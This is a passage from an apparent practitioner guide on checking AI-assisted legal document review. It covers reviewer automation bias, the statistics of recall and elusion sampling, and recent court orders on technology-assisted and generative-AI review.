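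*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice wrong suggestions. It asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled the errors. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted.

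Many relevance errors at Kestrel are of that last kind, because the reviewer has to know what the protocol means by a failure. But the 31% isn't a forecast for attorneys. It also doesn't measure the harm from seeing suggestions, because every worker saw them, and the workers might have done just as badly without any.

Attorneys may be less prone to automation bias than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the other studies that tested such experts found a much weaker bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, found no evidence of over-reliance, though it calls for longer studies. An attorney who knows the case is in a similar position to these experts.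 A contract reviewer coding hundreds of documents a day may behave more like an online worker, but none of these experiments tested contract reviewers.

If a second model does the checking, the first model's call can sway it too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave language models earlier labels along with the material to judge. On industry data that people had labeled, this blocked 48% of the error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct calls toward a wrong label. Telling the models to disregard the labels didn't reduce the overall effect. If Kestrel uses a second model, it shouldn't include the first model's call in the input.

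### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a "four-eyes" protocol depends on how often the second person reaches a separate decision. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the responsive documents, and the second copies the first a share *k* of the time. If the team keeps every document that either reviewer marks responsive, it loses only the documents that both miss:

share missed by both = m × (k + (1 − k) × m)

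If each misses 30% and they work independently, *k* is zero and together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second copies the first 80% of the time, together they miss 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 26%.

Reviewers who work separately can still miss many of the same documents, because some documents are hard for everyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responsive documents are hard, and each reviewer misses 90% of those and 15% of the rest. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Two reviewers who never see each other's calls would both miss the same 180 documents, or 18%, compared with 9% if their errors were unrelated.

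| Who reads the 1,000 responsive documents | Missed by everyone | Recovered by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | |
| Two, and the second copies 80% of the time | 258 | 42 |
| Two working separately, with some documents hard for both | 180 | 120 |
| Two working separately, with unrelated misses | 90 | 210 |

If these 1,000 documents are part of a group of 10,000, reading all 10,000 a second time at $1 each costs about $48 per recovered document in the last row and $238 in the copying row. Keeping every document that either reviewer selects also adds nonresponsive ones. If each reviewer independently marks 5% of the nonresponsive documents as responsive, almost 10% of them will be kept. Having an expert decide the documents the reviewers disagree on avoids most of these errors.

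The same arithmetic applies if both reviewers copy the software instead of each other. To detect copying, the team can hide the earlier call on a random tenth of the documents. A second reviewer who copies 80% of the time will disagree with the first only a fifth as often when the call is visible as when it is hidden.

### Protecting the check and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. They then have to read every document properly, so the team loses the time a suggestion might have saved. Reviewers who see the software's decision afterward may also stick to their own too firmly, as people in the ten datasets often did.

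Berger and colleagues suggest instead that a person and the AI decide separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did worse than showing advice because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

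Suppose Kestrel tries this on its 12,000 selected documents, and its reviewers reject 70% of the 4,000 nonresponsive documents and 5% of the 8,000 responsive ones. They would disagree with the software on 3,200 documents, and an expert would need 46 to 80 hours to decide them. If the expert is always right, 1,200 errors remain, compared with 1,600 if the reviewers' calls stand. The expert should see each document without learning who made which call.

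An independent check only works if the people doing it can do the task. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. In seven tests on that dataset, people also saw explanations or other information about the AI. In three of the seven, this worked better than keeping their decisions separate from the AI's. If Kestrel's reviewers don't understand the protocol, they need training before independence will help.

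A cheaper option is to hide only the software's reasons until the reviewer has made a decision. The software can still highlight relevant passages, which are easier to check than an argument. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. But highlights also direct the reviewer's attention, so if the software highlights page two of the service report, the reviewer may miss something relevant on page nine.

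The screen should also make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. Kestrel should require a written reason for both or for neither. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after each rejection. These people let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Paying a bonus to the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference.

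### Planted documents and overturn logs

To measure whether reviewers are still checking the software's calls, the team can plant documents that its experts have already classified and show some of them with a deliberately wrong call. If a reviewer corrects 35 of 50 such calls, the catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The wrong calls should resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers who catch every swapped digit may still miss errors of interpretation. The team also has to correct the planted errors before the production goes out.

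Planting documents may not make reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people whose first three suggestions were all wrong checked the later ones no better than people whose first three were all right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. This evidence is weak because the students described their own habits, and the more careful ones may have found more fabrications because they checked more. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed seems worth trying, but neither study tested it.

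An overturn log can show how a reviewer's behavior changes over time. It should record the software's call, the reviewer's first call, whether the reviewer had seen the software's call before making their own, and the final decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that proving a psychological bias usually takes several data points, because a single wrong decision could have many causes.

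The log also needs to record whether the software and the reviewer were right. Each week, an expert could decide 50 calls that reviewers overturned and 50 that they accepted, without seeing the software's or the reviewers' answers. That takes about two hours. If the team checked only overturned calls, it would never find the software errors that reviewers accepted.

Suppose a reviewer's overturn rate falls from 9% to 3% in a month. The software may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped checking. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the planted errors, it is more likely that the software improved. Reading time is a poor substitute for this test, since people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

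### Checking summaries and chronologies

Attorneys also use AI to summarize documents and put events in order. As Cameron points out, the Redgrave study tested neither use, and it isn't clear how anyone would build a comparable test. When two experts mark documents as responsive or not, someone can count how often they agree. But if each expert writes a chronology of the seal's failures, they may choose different events and describe them differently without either being wrong, so there is no single correct chronology to test against.

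Citations help only partly. Cameron credits Maura Grossman with the point that a citation shows the software looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly. Suppose Kestrel's software writes, "In March 2021, engineering learned that the seal was defective," and cites a real email in which an engineer reports a customer's complaint but says he doubts that the seal was to blame.

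The assistant in the default judgment study showed only quotations that its software had found in the court files. Its recommendation on the date of the last payment was still wrong in about 13% of cases.

Attorneys still need to check that each source exists. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, which Judge William Matthewman discusses in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, an expert's declaration allegedly contained AI-generated references to academic articles that didn't exist. The court suggested that attorneys may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations. For a chronology, the attorney should also open each cited document and decide what it says before rereading the software's sentence about it.

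Even a perfect citation check can't find a missing event, because a missing event has no citation. To look for omissions, an attorney who knows the documents can list ten important events before opening the chronology. If the chronology includes only eight of them, the other two are missing, but this is a poor basis for estimating how many important events are missing overall. Even if the ten were a random sample of the important events, the chronology could contain anywhere from 44% to 97% of all important events, and another attorney might have listed a different ten.

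## Testing the whole review before production

At the last pause point, an attorney decides whether the review can stop and the documents can go to the other side. To decide, the attorney needs to know roughly what share of the responsive documents the review found, what the missed ones are like, and what it would cost to find more.

Recall alone isn't enough to decide when to stop reviewing, because it doesn't show which documents are missing. The cost of continuing also matters. In continuous active learning, Cormack and Grossman suggest judging that cost by how often responsive documents still turn up. If 200 of the last 1,000 documents reviewed were responsive, finding the next one will take about five readings, or $5 at $1 a reading. If 20 were responsive, it will take about 50 readings, or $50. The cost usually rises as fewer responsive documents remain.

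### An elusion test that misses most of the errors

In an elusion test, attorneys read a random sample of the documents that the review set aside and estimate how many responsive ones are left. The result depends heavily on which set-aside documents they sample.

Consider another invented review of 100,000 documents, this one using continuous active learning. Reviewers code 20,000 documents responsive, of which 16,000 are truly responsive, and reject 10,000. Nobody reads the other 70,000. The attorneys sample 1,500 of the unread documents and find 15 responsive ones, or 1%, so about 700 of the 70,000 should be responsive. Recall appears to be

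16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 700) = 95.8%

With a sample of this size, the unread documents probably include between 390 and 1,150 responsive ones, which would put recall between 93% and 98%.

Now suppose the reviewers misunderstood the protocol and 30% of the documents they rejected were responsive. That adds 3,000 missed documents, and recall is really

16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 700 + 3,000) = 81.2%

This is far outside the range of 93% to 98%, because the range allows only for chance in drawing the sample, not for documents that the attorneys could never have drawn. Reading 10,000 unread documents instead of 1,500 would only narrow the range around the same wrong estimate. If the attorneys had drawn their 1,500 from all 80,000 set-aside documents, they would have found about 69 responsive ones instead of 15.

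An agreement to "sample the null set" doesn't settle which documents to sample, because people use the term differently. Kilpatrick's *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got*, a law firm's note, gives the example of documents that the software marked not responsive. Favro's 2023 court order, *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, also includes documents that people read and rejected. The parties should state which meaning they intend.

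### Why Redgrave's check reported 100%

According to Cameron, the contract reviewers in the Redgrave study checked their own work by sampling the documents they had set aside, and this sample indicated that they had found 100% of the responsive documents. The expert's random sample of the whole collection indicated that they had found 64%.

According to Cormack and Grossman's figures, the reviewers coded 47 of the expert's 73 responsive documents as responsive and rejected 24. The other two were among the documents nobody had read when the review stopped. A sample of unread documents could have revealed only more like those two. Even if the expert had coded that sample, and it had been large enough to measure the unread documents exactly, the recall estimate would have been 47 out of 49, or 96%.

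Cameron also points out that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the software learns from the mistake and may rank similar documents lower. That effect was probably small here, since the software still showed reviewers 71 of the 73 documents, although they had to read 76% of the collection to reach them.

Cameron notes that Redgrave attributed the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general. Some of the 24 rejections may also be reasonable disagreements about relevance. But the 100% figure came from a test of the software's ranking, and human decisions caused nearly all of the loss, so an attorney who relied on that figure would have relied on the wrong test. A test of the whole review has to include every document that could have gone into the production, including those that reviewers or the software excluded.

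### How many documents to sample

The expert in the Redgrave study read 1,000 documents, but his estimate of recall depends on only the 73 he considered responsive. The other 927 tell us nothing about what share of the responsive documents a review found. An approximate margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ responsive documents in the sample)

For the generative tool, which found 64 of the 73 responsive documents, this gives 87.7% plus or minus 7.5 points. A more exact method gives the published interval of 77.9% to 94.2%, which extends further below the estimate than above it. "95% confidence" means that if the expert drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. Halving the margin would require a sample with four times as many responsive documents, or about 4,000 documents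 in total.

Ahmadia and colleagues warn of a related mistake. Lawyers often cite a sample of about 385 documents as enough for a margin of 5 points, but when the sample is used to measure recall, all 385 must be responsive. If Kestrel drew only 385 documents from its collection, where 10% are responsive, about 38 would be responsive and the margin would be about 13 points. The table shows how the problem grows as responsive documents become rarer, assuming a true recall of 80%.

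| Richness | Responsive documents in a sample of 1,000 | Margin of error for recall | Sample needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 8 points | 2,500 |
| 7.3% (the Redgrave collection) | 73 | 9 points | 3,400 |
| 2% | 20 | 18 points | 12,300 |

Reading 12,300 documents would take 176 to 308 hours, which few cases would justify. Sampling only the null set doesn't avoid the problem. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example of 500,000 documents with a richness of 2%. The review marks 8,500 documents responsive. Attorneys then sample 1,500 of the rest and find ten responsive documents. Elusion is only 0.67%, but estimated recall is 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater because this calculation treats the 2% richness as exact, although it also came from a sample.

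They suggest a simpler calculation when a sample contains no responsive documents. At 95% confidence, the true share of responsive documents is then at most about 3 divided by the sample size. If Kestrel's attorneys read 300 documents from its null set of 88,000 and found none responsive, at most about 1% of the set, or 880 documents, would be responsive. Since the review found 8,000 responsive documents, its recall would be at least about 90%. If it had found only 500, the same sample result would mean that recall could be as low as about 36%.

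### Sampling each group separately

Attorneys can also use stratified sampling, which means dividing the collection into groups, drawing a random sample from each and weighting each result by the size of its group. Gilbert (2018), an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, adopted this design for any party that used technology-assisted review. The party samples 500 documents that it coded responsive, 500 that a reviewer coded nonresponsive and 2,000 that the software excluded from human review.

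| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 20,000 | 500 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Read and rejected | 10,000 | 500 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Unread | 70,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 700 |

Recall is 16,000 ÷ 19,700, or 81.2%, with a margin of about 2.2 points. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents would have a margin of about 3.2 points, and matching the stratified sample's margin would take more than 6,000. The stratified sample is more precise because it draws a larger share of its documents from the rejected ones, where the number of missed documents is hardest to estimate. The weighting is essential because simply adding up the three samples would give 400 out of 570, or 70%.

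The separate results also show that, in this review, the reviewers caused about four times as many misses as the software.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample of all the documents for most reviews, even if the team used several review methods, because it is easier to design and explain. In their example, people read 200,000 documents, active learning handles 300,000 and a generative tool classifies 500,000. The review had found 350 of the 400 responsive documents in a sample of 1,600, so its estimated recall is 87.5%, plus or minus 3.3 points.

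That result could hide a failure in one of the three methods. Suppose richness is the same in each group, so that about 80 of the 400 responsive documents come from the group that people read. If people found only 48 of those and the software found 302 of the other 320, recall would be 60% for the people and 94% for the software, but still 87.5% overall. The attorney needs to know about the lower recall if the people's group holds the research department's files. Separate samples are worthwhile when some groups matter more to the case than others, or when the team suspects that one method did worse. Otherwise, a single sample is enough.

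### Who codes the sample

The Broiler Chicken order calls for a subject-matter expert, an attorney who knows the requests and the issues in the case, to code the sample. If the original reviewers coded it, they would tend to repeat their mistakes, and the test would count those mistakes as correct.

The order also requires the party to mix the three samples and remove any sign of which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it. An expert who knows that a document came from the unread group might skim it. The expert can be someone who took part in the original review, as long as the earlier coding stays hidden.

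Ahmadia and colleagues would add a second pass, in which the coders see the original decision wherever it differs from theirs and may change their minds. This can correct oversights, but it also tends to make the review look better. Suppose the expert marks 100 sample documents responsive and the review found 80 of them. If the expert then decides that five of the 20 missed documents are not responsive, recall rises from 80% to 84% (80 of 95). Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every change. The team should also calculate recall before and after the second pass, and have a second expert decide the disputed documents if the difference affects whether the review can stop.

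### What courts have required

Maura Grossman signed the Broiler Chicken order as special master, a person whom a court appoints to handle particular disputes. The order applies the same kind of test to a review by people alone, with 2,500 rejected documents in the sample instead of 500. The other side receives copies of the missed documents, and the parties discuss them along with the recall estimate. If the set-aside documents still include a substantial number of responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the test. The order assumes that the collection is already complete, so it doesn't test the search terms.

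Two years later, in a case about peanut farmers, U.S. District Court, E.D. Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) reused much of this wording but simplified the design. A party samples 300 of the documents it coded responsive. It then samples enough of the set-aside documents to bring the margin of error for recall down to 3 percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 documents. In the invented review, about 2,200 set-aside documents would be enough. At Kestrel, where responsive documents are rarer, the party would reach the limit with a margin of about 4 points.

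The Virginia order requires the expert to code both samples together without knowing which is which, but it sets the size of the second sample after the expert has coded the first. An expert who codes the 300 documents first will know that they all came from the responsive group. A party could avoid this by estimating the second sample's size from its earlier quality checks.

Parties still disagree about whether to sample the whole collection or only part of it. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, Express Scripts proposed using continuous active learning. According to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the plaintiffs objected that the proposal had no stopping rule or preset measures and sampled the null set instead of the whole collection. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) lists the stopping rule, the validation process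 and the recall target among the points that Magistrate Judge Singh resolved in April 2025. Kilpatrick attributes her rulings mainly to reasonableness, transparency and fairness. If Express Scripts' null set held only unread documents, its test could have had the same gap as Redgrave's. If it also included documents that reviewers had rejected, sampling it would have covered both kinds of missed documents.

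In August 2026, a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to order two of the three checks that plaintiffs wanted (quoted in Berman, 2026, *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*). Both sides agreed to sample the documents coded not responsive. The plaintiffs also wanted a sample of the documents coded responsive, but the court refused because this would show only whether the defendants had produced too much, which the rules don't forbid.

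Sampling the responsive group can change the estimate of recall, which depends on how many responsive documents the review found, even though it can't turn up a missed document. In the Redgrave sample, the reviewers marked about 120 documents responsive and missed 26 others. If all 120 were correct, recall would be 120 out of 146, or 82%. The expert agreed with only 47 of them, so recall was 47 out of 73, or 64%. A party that won't sample its responsive group can still report how many documents it probably missed, but it shouldn't use that number to calculate recall unless it has a reliable estimate of precision from another source.

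The third check would have tested the documents that never entered the review. The court called it duplicative because the parties had already agreed to sample those documents before the review began, though it acknowledged that the authorities are split. Berman adds that a bad result so late could force the defendants to start over. Kestrel's early sample of the documents its search terms removed serves the same purpose. But if Kestrel's understanding of the request changes during the review, that sample is no longer enough, and someone should check the excluded documents again.

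Courts haven't settled on one method. In July 2026, the parties to the Zelis antitrust case in Massachusetts were still submitting competing proposals. Their *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists validation of search terms and TAR among the disputed points.

### The dispute in Deal Genius

A requesting party may not have to accept a low elusion rate. In the 2018 case *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the defendants wanted to discuss more search terms only if the plaintiffs had reason to believe certain documents were missing, while the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The plaintiffs' approach has an advantage because they can't easily point to a gap in files they have never seen. Favro, a special master in Illinois, relied on that case in 2023 when deciding what should happen after a sample.

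The case was a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius had repeated some of its email searches and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 documents from the null set and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At O2COOL's request, it ran one more search term on the null set, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. O2COOL proposed another term that matched 18 new documents, or 50 including attachments and related messages. Deal Genius refused to review them, arguing that the request was late and unrelated to the two relevant documents in the sample.

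Favro ordered the review. He estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502. Reading everything to find them would have been out of proportion to the case, but reading 50 documents was not. He also doubted the elusion test, because the sample had included none of the 28 documents that the new search term found.

His order is sensible, but that last argument is weak. The sample covered about 0.4% of the null set, so it had roughly a 90% chance of missing all 28 documents even if Deal Genius had drawn it perfectly. The test had already indicated that hundreds of relevant documents remained, so it would have been a mistake to read the 0.08% rate as a sign of success. With only two relevant documents in the sample, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000, but even 70 is more than the 54 that the repeated searches had produced, in addition to those Deal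 Genius had produced earlier.

Favro also cautions that irrelevant documents lower the elusion rate without improving the search. Deal Genius had loaded two people's entire mailboxes, including years that were irrelevant to the case. Adding 70,000 newsletters to the unread documents in the invented review would cut elusion from 1% to 0.5%, but the review would still have missed the same 700 documents. Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate parties might agree to accept, which in the Deal Genius case would have allowed more than 13,000 missed documents.

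### What to do when the test fails

Suppose the attorneys in the invented review expected to find about 90% of the responsive documents, but the test result is 81%. They could proceed as follows.

1. Keep the result. If a team keeps drawing new samples, it will eventually get a good one by luck. For example, if recall is really 70%, a sample with 100 responsive documents has about a 16% chance of showing 75% or more. With three samples, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.
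2. Sort the missed documents by the decision that excluded them. Here about 3,000 of the 3,700 were rejected by reviewers, and the rest were never read.
3. Look for a common cause. The expert reads the missed sample documents and compares them with the protocol. If most of the rejected ones are noise complaints, the reviewers need a clearer rule. If most of the unread ones are in Portuguese, the software needs examples in Portuguese or someone has to read those documents.
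4. Fix the cause where it is cheapest. Reading the 10,000 rejected documents again would take about three readings for each responsive one. Reading the 70,000 unread documents would take about 100. Lowering the software's cut-off is a common remedy for low recall, but it would waste money here.
5. Apply the fix to all the affected documents, and add the missed documents from the sample to the production once someone has checked them for privilege.
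6. Test again with new documents. If only the rejected group changed, a fresh sample from that group can replace the old one, and the other two results still stand. If the team retrained the software or rewrote the prompt, it has to repeat the whole test.

If the second reading recovers 2,400 of the 3,000 wrongly rejected documents, recall rises to 93%. The remaining 1,300 missed documents may not be worth finding, depending on what they are. Each missed document in the sample of 2,000 unread ones represents about 35 others. If one is an engineer's warning about the seal, there may be dozens of similar emails. The attorneys should search for them by author, date and subject before ending the review.

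When further work would cost too much for what it is likely to find, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that the parties may agree to accept a lower figure than they had planned. They also recommend recording the first failure and the repairs, since a production that failed a test and then passed may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested.

### Whether to set a recall target

Lawyers often treat 75% or 80% recall as adequate. The Broiler Chicken order may have encouraged this, because it calls a recall estimate of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review when an expert codes the sample. But it also says that a lower figure doesn't necessarily make a review inadequate and a higher one doesn't necessarily make it adequate.

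Ahmadia and colleagues object to a fixed recall target because the effort should be proportional to the case. A patent suit over technical documents may justify more searching than a routine employment claim. They also point out that recall doesn't measure precision, so a review could reach 95% recall while producing nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one. A target also gives a harmless duplicate the same weight as a decisive memo, and the same review can score differently depending on who codes the sample.

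It can also be hard to choose a target before anyone has seen the documents. In *Da Silva Moore* (2012), the court thought it unlikely that judges could approve a stopping point before the software was trained and someone had checked its results.

The main argument for a target is that without one, a team that has spent its budget can persuade itself that any result is good enough. The other side worries about this too, which is presumably why the *Insulin Pricing* plaintiffs wanted measures set in advance. Even Ahmadia and colleagues advise teams to write down their target metrics before the review begins. They are more wary of promising the other side a specific number, and suggest that any such promise include a way to change the number for good cause.

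A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold beforehand and use it to decide when to investigate. If Kestrel sets 80% and the result is lower, the attorneys would have to find out why, then either continue the review or record their reasons for stopping. Even if the result is higher, they would still have to read the missed documents.

The parties also have to specify whether the recall target applies to the estimate or to the bottom of its confidence interval. Suppose they agree on 75% and draw a simple random sample that contains 100 responsive documents. An estimate of 76% would meet the target, although true recall could easily be 68%. To be reasonably sure that recall was at least 75%, they would need an estimate of about 83%, or about 79% if the sample contained 400 responsive documents. If they don't agree on which figure counts, they will probably argue about it after they have seen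 the result.

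## Recording the checks and defending them in court

Suppose the city learns months after the production that Kestrel withheld a customer's complaint about a noisy pump. By then the reviewer may have left and the vendor may have replaced the language model, so Kestrel can explain the decision only from its team's written records. Wilson Aerospace lost its privilege over documents it sent to Boeing. It had refused to disclose the search terms behind its privilege screen and couldn't show that the screen was reasonable.

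### What to write down

For any decision that affects many documents, the team should record what it decided, who decided it, what that person had seen, which prompt and model were in use, what sample supported the decision, and why anything changed. An entry for Kestrel might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Run prompt version 6 on all 100,000 documents |
| Decided by | D. Reyes, subject-matter expert, March 9 |
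| What she saw | The test result, prompt versions 5 and 6, and the 18 responsive documents the software missed |
| Software | Product release, model name and version, settings (saved with the prompt) |
| Sample | 1,000 documents drawn at random on March 5. Two reviewers who hadn't worked on the prompt coded them without seeing the software's calls |
| Result | Software found 82 of 100 responsive documents (recall 82%, interval 73% to 89%) and selected 40 others |
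| Threshold | Investigate below 80% recall (set on March 2) |
| Change from version 5 | Added noise complaints that mention the shaft or the seal, following ruling 7 in the protocol |
| Limits | The sample had no documents in Portuguese, so people will read those |

The record includes the date the threshold was set to show that nobody chose it to fit the result. It includes what the expert saw because a person who has read the software's explanation is a weaker check on it. The team should also save the software's output for every document. The prompt alone may not be enough to reproduce a decision, since a vendor can retire a model and even the same model may give a different output on a second run.

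Other judgment points need different attachments. For admitting data to the tool, the team keeps the vendor's contract and the protective order clause that allows the upload. For culling, it keeps each search term, the number of documents it matched, and the sample of removed documents. For privilege, it keeps the list of people with the date of each label change, and for release, the exact list of files the attorney approved. Calls on single documents don't need a written entry, because the review platform can log the reviewer, the time and both calls automatically. Recording 40 larger decisions at 15 minutes each would take ten hours.

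Kestrel may have to disclose facts such as sample sizes and model versions, or may want to. It will have a better chance of keeping the attorneys' reasoning about the case private if it records that reasoning in a separate file.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In January 2026, it was still unclear how US courts would treat document review done by generative AI. In *The Scaffolding*, Malhotra and Lombardo recall predicting then that courts would start to set rules for it, while conceding that "we are not there yet." On June 30, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California signed an order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, an antitrust suit by people who paid for LinkedIn's premium service.

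ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that in May LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would use aiR, Relativity's generative tool, to help filter out nonresponsive documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final responsiveness calls, and that people would check samples from each category of result. The tool would review 204,444 documents.

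The judge denied all three of the plaintiffs' requests. They had asked her to forbid the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians (the employees whose records it was searching), and to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people validating the results.

The plaintiffs objected to using search strings to narrow the collection first, but they hadn't shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that their concern "might be warranted" if they had. Earlier courts had allowed search terms before TAR, and she applied the same principle. She also considered the burden of dropping the strings, which would have meant processing several terabytes, since two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes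 of files. She ordered the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days, and by early August commentary on the case had reported no further ruling on them.

The plaintiffs' underlying worry was reasonable, because the software never analyzes documents that the search terms have removed. But they hadn't asked for a sample of those documents, which could have shown whether the terms were too narrow.

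The judge treated the request for metrics as "discovery on discovery," meaning an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts disfavor it unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in the production. The plaintiffs pointed only to the number of documents under review, and she held that this was not enough. The existing order on electronic documents also required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out nonresponsive documents. The judge described aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had met this requirement by disclosing its use.

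Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) concludes from the order that generative AI review has to meet the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as any other method. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) likewise predicts that courts will treat it as a new form of TAR. That seems likely, but the order came from one magistrate judge and binds no other court.

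The order is weaker authority for letting software make the final calls, because the plaintiffs never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan and the judge didn't have to decide whether it was acceptable. She also had no error rates before her. In an analysis for DLA Piper (2026), Reema Holz and Andrew Peck, the retired judge who approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore*, call the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for the final calls. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, read it favorably for producing parties but acknowledge that the judge did not say she was approving the use of AI. Kestrel can cite *Schulte* to support culling before AI review and to oppose an audit based on speculation, but it would still need its own test results to defend its software's calls.

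### What parties have had to disclose

Two days after *Schulte*, another magistrate judge in the same district ordered a party to open part of its review. The case was *FTC v. Uber*, in which Uber was using an older kind of TAR. (It is separate from the 2024 Uber litigation, in which a court ordered the company to disclose its recall and richness.)

According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and described its production as 25% complete. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) projected a total of 72,000, which it called "shockingly low," while Uber said the total would be nearer 156,000 because its 25% estimate had excluded Slack messages. Uber's responsiveness rate was about 10%, which Uber attributed to its broad search terms and the FTC attributed to reviewers reading relevance too narrowly. Judge Thomas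 Hixson saw no way to settle that disagreement without data, so he ordered Uber to produce 300 randomly chosen, unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked nonresponsive when they first trained the software.

A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem. If 5% of the documents that reviewers marked nonresponsive were actually responsive, the sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Out of every 1,000 documents, Uber would have coded 100 responsive and wrongly rejected 45, so it would be missing almost a third of the responsive ones if the training documents resembled the rest. The sample tests only the human coding, so it can't reveal mistakes that the software made on its own.

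Uber argued that the training documents were work product because they would reveal its attorneys' thinking. Hixson replied that, by that reasoning, the responsive documents would be work product too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because the production was due in 11 days.

The two rulings are compatible, though the difference between the cases is small. The FTC could point to a suspiciously small production and an unexplained responsiveness rate, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs could point only to the size of the review population. The FTC also asked to see documents instead of statistics. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, add that courts have long disagreed about how much a party must reveal about TAR, and that the result may depend on whether the parties had already agreed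 on a protocol.

Parties can agree to disclose far more than a court would order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the order the parties negotiated in *James v. Cerebras* in July. Under the order, a party that uses AI for review must disclose the model and its version, where it runs, the culling done before the AI review, the types of documents the AI can't handle, and every prompt. If the party changes a prompt, it must send the other side a marked-up copy within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded, with an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%.

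Kestrel's log would make most of those disclosures easy, but the 3% limit gives the other side little protection when responsive documents are rare. If only 3% of a collection were responsive, a party could produce nothing and still meet the limit.

Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Cerebras*, where the parties gave generative AI its own rules, with *Schulte*, where the judge treated it as TAR, and describes the difference as an unresolved split. The two cases conflict less than this suggests, because the *Cerebras* judge entered the parties' agreement and didn't decide a dispute. Still, a party that wants to see the other side's metrics should negotiate for them at the start of the case, as the paper advises.

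### Prompts and work product

A prompt for document review resembles a review protocol, which is normally attorney work product. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend that counsel write the prompts and label them as work product. They warn that if a party describes a prompt in a declaration, the other side could argue that the party has waived the protection. But they think it is still unsettled whether courts will protect prompts, or the reasons a tool such as aiR writes for each decision.

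Parties can also reduce this uncertainty by agreement. In *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, the Connecticut case with the permissive protective order, the parties agreed to treat prompts, outputs, logs and model settings as work product. Duane Morris notes that the court can still order disclosure for good cause, and that the agreement does not change the duty to disclose the basis of an expert's testimony.

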